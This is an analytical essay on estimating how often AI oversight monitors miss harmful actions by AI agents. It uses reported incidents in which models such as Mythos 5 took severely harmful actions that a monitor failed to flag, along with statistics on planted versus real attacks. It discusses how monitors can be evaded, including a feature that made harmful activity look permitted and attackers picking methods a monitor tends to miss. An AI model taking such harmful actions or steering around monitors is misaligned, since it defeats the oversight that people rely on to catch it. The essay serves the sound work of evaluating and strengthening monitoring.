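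Anthropic seems right to count the Mythos 5 transcript as a miss, though that depends on what counts as a catch. The transcript contains nearly 1,900 actions, so a flag rate of 1% means about 19 flags. But in April the monitor flagged about 1% of all internal traffic. If the newer version behaves similarly, a harmless transcript of the same length would get about as many flags, so this one wouldn't stand out.

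### What one miss in three can show

Even if the monitor misses real attacks no more often than planted ones, it will sometimes miss one of three. If it misses each attack with probability 10%, independently, the chance that it misses at least one of three is

1 − 0.9³ = 27%

The table gives the same calculation for other miss rates.

| Miss rate on planted attacks | Chance of missing at least one of three | Chance of missing at least two |
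| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 27% | 2.8% |
| 29% | 64% | 20% |

The last row corresponds to the April test most like these incidents. In that test, an earlier version of the monitor missed 2 of 7 internal transcripts that Anthropic had chosen for reckless or risky behaviour. Given that result, one miss in three is unsurprising; it would be surprising only if planted tests had put the miss rate at around 1%. The exact two-sided 95% interval for one miss in three runs from 0.8% to 90.6%, which rules out very little.

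Testing on a few more incidents would be much more informative. With eight independent incidents, a tester could reject a miss rate of 10% if the monitor missed three or more. A monitor that missed half of all real attacks would miss that many 86% of the time.

Auto mode also missed one of the three incidents, but a different one. Two monitors that each missed one incident at random would miss different ones two-thirds of the time, so this is weak evidence that each safeguard tends to catch what the other misses.

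Anthropic's explanation of the miss is better evidence than the count. Anthropic traces the miss to one feature of the Mythos 5 transcript, which made the activity look permitted. When it removed that feature and reran the monitor, the monitor flagged about 50% of the same actions, up from about 1%. A difference that large is good evidence that the feature caused the miss.

The experiment doesn't establish that planted attacks lack this feature, or how many real attacks have it. About planted attacks, Anthropic says only that red-teaming monitors against this problem is crucial, which suggests that its earlier tests did not cover it well. A simulated version of the scenario provides some evidence about real attacks. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and the feature was present in about three-quarters of those. It was also present whenever two newer models did serious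 harm, which happened in about a third of their runs. Anthropic warns that the artificial setting may have encouraged the feature, so it could be less common in real attacks.

One of the two catches was also partly luck. Anthropic says the monitor would probably have missed the internal model's attack if the model hadn't happened to make a certain remark. Two misses in three incidents would have been hard to reconcile with a miss rate of 10%. One miss in three could be chance, but the explanation and the lucky catch make it likely that the monitor does worse on incidents like these than on most planted attacks.

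Comparing the monitor's scores could show with less data whether planted attacks are easier to detect than real ones. If both were equally hard to detect, a real attack's score would be equally likely to fall at any rank among the planted ones. With 100 planted attacks and three real ones, the chance that a real attack has the lowest score would then be 3/103, or about 3%. Outsiders could make this comparison if a company published the flag rate of every planted transcript, not just how many the monitor caught.

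### How a small shift in scores changes the miss rate

The signal detection formulas from baggage screening show how much a difficulty mismatch can matter. Suppose the monitor's scores follow the same model, normally distributed, with attacks averaging d standard deviations above harmless transcripts. To flag only 0.1% of harmless transcripts, the monitor needs a threshold of 3.09, so

miss rate = Φ(3.09 − d)

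where Φ is again the normal distribution function. Changing the false-positive rate changes the threshold.

| Average attack score, in standard deviations above harmless traffic | Miss rate at 1% false positives | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 3% | 10% |
| 4 | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 3 | 25% | 54% | 76% |

If planted attacks score 5 on average and real ones 4, a monitor with a 0.1% false-positive rate misses 3% of planted attacks and 18% of real ones. If real ones score 3, it misses more than half of them. Lowering the false-positive rate to spare reviewers widens the gap between the two miss rates, so unrealistic planted attacks understate the real miss rate by more. With planted attacks at 5 and real ones at 4, the gap is about 4 percentage points at a false-positive rate of 1% and 29 points at 0.01%.

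The model gives a rough estimate of the shift in scores in the Mythos 5 incident, although real scores won't follow a normal curve exactly. For a monitor that flags 1% of harmless actions, an average score of 2.3 gives a flag rate of 50%, and an average of 0 gives a flag rate of 1%. The feature that Anthropic removed had therefore lowered the scores by about 2.3 standard deviations, more than the difference between the 5 and the 3 in the table.

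Suppose again that planted attacks score 5 and real ones 4, so the true miss rates are 2.8% and 18.1%. Planting more attacks only narrows the interval around 2.8%, when the rate we want to estimate is 18.1%.

| Planted attacks | Misses | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 100 | 3 | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 28 | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 281 | 3.1% |

Only the smallest test gives a bound above 18.1%, and that is because it is so imprecise.

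Survey statisticians have a way to express how little such a large sample is worth. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) uses a formula by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng to find the size of the simple random sample that would have the same average squared error as a biased one. Here the bias is 15.3 percentage points, or 0.153, and its square is 0.0235. A random sample of m real attacks would have an average squared error of

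0.181 × 0.819 / m

which equals 0.0235 when m is about 6. Both 100 planted attacks and 10,000 are therefore worth about six real ones for estimating the real miss rate.

Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version of this result in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error is theoretically and practically doable*. Even with unlimited synthetic examples, a model's true error can differ from its error on those examples by up to a certain distance between the real and synthetic distributions. This distance measures how differently the model performs on real and synthetic examples of similar kinds, so a better generator gives a tighter bound. Their method combines synthetic data with a small labelled sample of real data, which for a monitor means the real attacks that the tester lacks.

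### Correcting for the mix of easy and hard attacks

A tester can correct part of the mismatch by sorting the planted attacks by difficulty. Suppose a company plants 300 attacks and assigns each to a difficulty class before running the monitor.

| Class | Planted | Misses | Miss rate | Share of planted attacks | Share of real attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 200 | 0 | 0% | 67% | 20% |
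| Medium | 80 | 4 | 5% | 27% | 30% |
| Hard | 20 | 8 | 40% | 7% | 50% |

The monitor misses 12 of 300, or 4%, and the exact 95% upper bound is 6.4%. But if half of real attacks are hard, as in the last column, the real miss rate is

0.2 × 0% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 21.5%

which is more than three times the upper bound.

The corrected estimate is also less precise than one from 300 attacks would normally be. Reweighting makes each easy attack count as 0.3 of an attack, each medium one as 1.125 and each hard one as 7.5, so the 20 hard attacks supply half the total weight. The statistician Leslie Kish proposed a simple measure of the loss:

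effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The weights add up to 300 and their squares to 1,244, so the effective sample size is 90,000 / 1,244, or about 72.

Even 72 is too high here. *balance* (2023), a paper on software for adjusting biased samples, explains that Kish's formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome. In this example, the class with the most misses has the heaviest weights. Calculating the standard error class by class gives 5.5 percentage points, the same as for 55 randomly chosen real attacks. In other cases, the formula can overstate the variance. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) compares three sets of weights with the same effective sample size and finds that the true variance ranges from 27% below what Kish's formula implies to 12% above it.

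With a standard error of 5.5 points, the 95% upper bound on the real miss rate is roughly 31%. If the company had planted the same total of 300 attacks but matched the real mix, with 60 easy, 90 medium and 150 hard, the standard error would have been about 2.1 points. Easy attacks take little effort to make, but they barely improve the estimate once the tester knows that the monitor catches them.

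The calculation assumes that the real mix is known, but nobody knows it for attacks by AI agents. If the mix were 50% easy, 30% medium and 20% hard, the estimated miss rate would be 9.5% instead of 21.5%. Shifting 10% of all attacks from easy to hard adds 4 percentage points to the estimate.

Reweighting also assumes that the monitor misses real hard attacks as often as planted hard ones. This can be false if the class is so broad that the real and planted attacks in it differ in ways that affect the miss rate. If the tester sorts attacks by transcript length, for example, reweighting corrects only for differences in length. It would not have helped with the Mythos 5 incident unless the tester had made a class for the feature that caused the miss. The tester also can't define "hard" as whatever the monitor missed, because the hard class's miss rate would then always be 100%.

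### A bound for an unknown mix

A tester who doesn't know the real mix may still be willing to limit how far it differs from the planted one. Let class i make up a share pᵢ of planted attacks and qᵢ of real ones, and let rᵢ be the monitor's miss rate on that class. Suppose that no class is more than Γ (gamma) times as common among real attacks as among planted ones, so that qᵢ ≤ Γpᵢ for every class. Then

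real miss rate = Σ qᵢrᵢ ≤ Γ × Σ pᵢrᵢ = Γ × planted miss rate

In the example, the hard class makes up 6.7% of planted attacks and 50% of real ones, so Γ is 7.5. The bound on the miss rate is therefore 7.5 × 4%, or 30%, and the actual miss rate is 21.5%.

The bound is loose because it lets every class's share grow at once, although the shares must add up to 100%. A tester who has a miss rate for each class can find the worst mix directly by giving the hardest class as large a share as Γ allows, then the next hardest, until the shares reach 100%.

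| Γ | Γ times the planted miss rate | Miss rate under the worst allowed mix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 20% | 17% |
| 7.5 | 30% | 22.5% |
| 15 | 60% | 40% |

The simple version needs no classes, so it works even when the tester can't say which attacks are hard, as long as a limit on Γ is believable. It also combines easily with sampling error, because the tester can multiply Γ by the upper bound on the planted miss rate, which gives 7.5 × 6.4%, or 48%.

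Unlike the uncorrected estimate, this bound improves as the tester plants more attacks. If Γ is 7.5, the tester must show that the monitor misses at most 1.33% of planted attacks to show that it misses at most 10% of real ones. That takes 224 planted attacks with no misses, instead of 29. Showing that it misses at most 1% of real attacks takes 2,246 instead of 299. Allowing for a mismatch of Γ therefore requires about Γ times as many planted attacks, which is a lot of work but possible.

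Γ is hard to justify when some classes are rare in the test. If a class makes up 0.1% of planted attacks, then setting Γ at 7.5 means claiming it makes up no more than 0.75% of real ones. The tester can avoid the problem by planting the same number of attacks in each class. With three classes, each is then a third of the planted attacks, and Γ can't exceed 3 whatever the real mix is, since no class can make up more than 100% of real attacks.

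As with planted bugs, none of these corrections covers a kind of attack that nobody planted. Its share of planted attacks is zero, so no finite Γ is large enough. Similarly, *Designing Randomized Experiments to Predict Unit-Specific Treatment Effects* (2023) states that a prediction from an experiment becomes an extrapolation unless every pattern of characteristics in the target population also appears in the sample.

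Anthropic acknowledges that none of its pre-release tests of the models had combined the conditions found in these incidents. It is adding tests that do, but it expects that other gaps in its testing remain.

### Kepler's injected planets

Astronomers use planted signals to correct real counts, and in their case the method works well. NASA's Kepler space telescope looked for planets by watching for transits, in which a planet passes in front of its star and slightly dims it. Software searched the measurements for repeated dips. Small planets and planets with long orbits are harder to detect, so the planets Kepler found are not a fair sample of those that exist.

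According to *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline I* (2013), earlier estimates of how many planets exist had typically assumed that Kepler's software preserved every transit signal. To measure the share it actually preserved, astronomers began adding simulated transits to the telescope's pixel data and running the usual software to see which ones it recovered.

*Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* (2017) describes how the final catalogue used these tests. The simulated signals went through the same processing as the real data, including the automated vetting used to select planet candidates from the dips. The astronomers then calculated the share of simulated signals recovered for each combination of orbital period and planet size, and used it to correct the count of real candidates of that kind. This is Mills's calculation for planted bugs, done separately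 for each class. The invented figures below show how it works.

| Kind of planet | Simulated signals recovered | Real planets found | Estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large, short orbit | 95% | 190 | 200 |
| Medium | 50% | 50 | 100 |
| Small, long orbit | 5% | 2 | 40 |
| All | | 242 | 340 |

An astronomer who simulated equal numbers of each class and used only the overall recovery rate of 50% would estimate 484 planets instead of 340. Dividing the number of real planets found in each class by that class's recovery rate removes the effect of the simulated mix. The astronomer doesn't need to know the real mix beforehand, because they can work it out from the estimates for each class.

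The Kepler team also deliberately planted many simulated long-period planets, because the software missed more of them and the team needed enough cases to measure how many. *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV* (2020) reports that, for most stars, the simulated signals ranged in strength from those the software never recovered to those it always did. Difficulty was therefore measured on a scale rather than assigned by a tester's judgement.

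In the invented example, the estimate of 40 small planets is based on finding only two, and the exact 95% interval for that count corresponds to a range of about 5 to 144 planets. Where the software recovers 0% of simulated signals, the correction would require dividing by zero, and the data provide no information about how many such planets exist.

The method suits planets because a simulated transit can closely resemble a real one. Astronomers know how the sizes of the planet and star and the orbit determine the depth and timing of the dip. The correction is less certain when the physics is less certain. In *Reproducibility, Methodological Robustness, and Synthetic-Domain Selection Properties of AFINO*, Balboa Corominas (2026) tested software that looks for regular pulses in the flares of stars. It selected 152 of 1,800 simulated signals (8.4%) and none of 1,800 simulated flares without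 pulses. Balboa Corominas declines to use these rates to correct counts for real stars, because that would require independent evidence that the simulations match real stars.

Planted attacks are less reliable stand-ins for real ones than the simulated pulses are, because no physical law predicts what sabotage by an AI agent looks like and testers have too few confirmed attacks to count by class. The class-by-class correction could work sooner for common misbehaviour such as overselling, where a company can collect hundreds of real cases.

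### When the attacker chooses the method

An AI agent that intended harm might choose a method that the monitor tends to miss, so the average miss rate over a mix of planted attacks can understate the real one. If the agent always uses the class of attack with the highest miss rate, the real miss rate is the highest of the rᵢ, however rare that class is among planted attacks. In the example, it is 40%, while the miss rate across all planted attacks was 4%.

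Anthropic's April tests include an extreme case, in which the monitor detected almost none of the attacks that used a human red-teamer's strongest strategy.

Measuring the worst class's miss rate takes many more attacks than measuring the average. The 40% in the example comes from 8 misses in 20, and its 95% upper bound is 61%. To show that a monitor misses at most 1% of attacks in each of ten classes, a tester would need at least 299 tests per class with no misses, or 2,990 in all.

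Picking out the class with the highest observed miss rate also exaggerates how bad that class is. Suppose the monitor misses 5% of attacks in each of ten classes, and the tester plants 20 per class. There is a 54% chance that the monitor will miss three or more attacks in at least one class, an observed miss rate of 15% or higher. The tester should plant a fresh set of attacks in the class that looks worst before reporting its miss rate.

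Anthropic argues that real attackers may not know a monitor's weaknesses. When it asked Mythos Preview and earlier models to guess the most important weaknesses of its monitoring, they did not name the ones Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic concluded that a model probably wouldn't exploit these weaknesses unless its instructions contained the details. On this view, gaps in coverage act much like a fixed reduction in recall, so the average is the right measure.

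The argument has some force, since an attacker who doesn't know which method works best can't reliably choose it. How much it helps depends on the share of attackers who do know. Suppose a share k know a method that the monitor never catches, and the monitor misses 21.5% of the others' attacks. The overall miss rate is

k + (1 − k) × 21.5%

which is 22% if k is 1%, 29% if it is 10% and 61% if it is 50%.

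The evidence that k is small is weaker. A model that meant to exploit a weakness might conceal it when asked. The argument also depends on secrecy, so Anthropic removed the details from the public version of its April report to keep them out of search results and future training data. A company that relies on this argument should repeat the test with each new model.

An agent can also use a method that the monitor misses without knowing that the monitor will miss it. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in any of the four incidents, yet its offline monitor would probably have missed one of the three it was tested on. The feature that caused the miss came from how the model approached its task. Agents' ignorance of a monitor's weaknesses therefore protects a company only if the monitor usually catches the methods that agents use on their own.

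### Planted attacks that are too hard

Planted attacks can also be harder to catch than real ones, in which case the test overstates the miss rate. In the score model, if planted attacks score 3 and real ones 5, the test shows a miss rate of 54% when the real rate is 3%. This is the safer error, but the resulting upper bound is too high to support any useful claim. It could also lead to poor decisions. For example, the company might lower the threshold to catch attacks that never occur and overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms.

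Planted attacks most easily become too hard when the red-teamer keeps only the ones that succeed. Suppose a red-teamer tries 50 attacks, 5 of which get past the monitor, and puts only those 5 in the test set. The monitor's miss rate on that set is 100%, but it missed only 10% of the attacks the red-teamer tried.

Reporting the best of many attempts has a similar effect. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on testing AI systems, warns against comparing the chance that an attack succeeds once with the chance that it succeeds at least once in many tries. A monitor that misses 1% of attacks has about a 95% chance of missing at least one of 299. A report that a red-teamer got through is therefore compatible with a very good monitor, unless it also gives the number of attempts.

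According to the same chapter, a test with only easy attacks can't distinguish between strong systems, and one with only expert attacks may not distinguish between weaker ones. It recommends a bank of attacks whose difficulty testers have already measured on many systems, so that each evaluation can draw on the full range. The Kepler team did something similar with signal strength. For monitors, a company would have to check that these difficulty ratings carry over, since an attack that is hard for one monitor may be easy for another.

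Even with a measured scale, the three incidents are too few to show where real attacks fall on it. If all three scored above the median planted attack, that would suggest that the planted attacks were too hard. But this would also happen about one time in eight if planted and real attacks were equally difficult and the incidents were independent.
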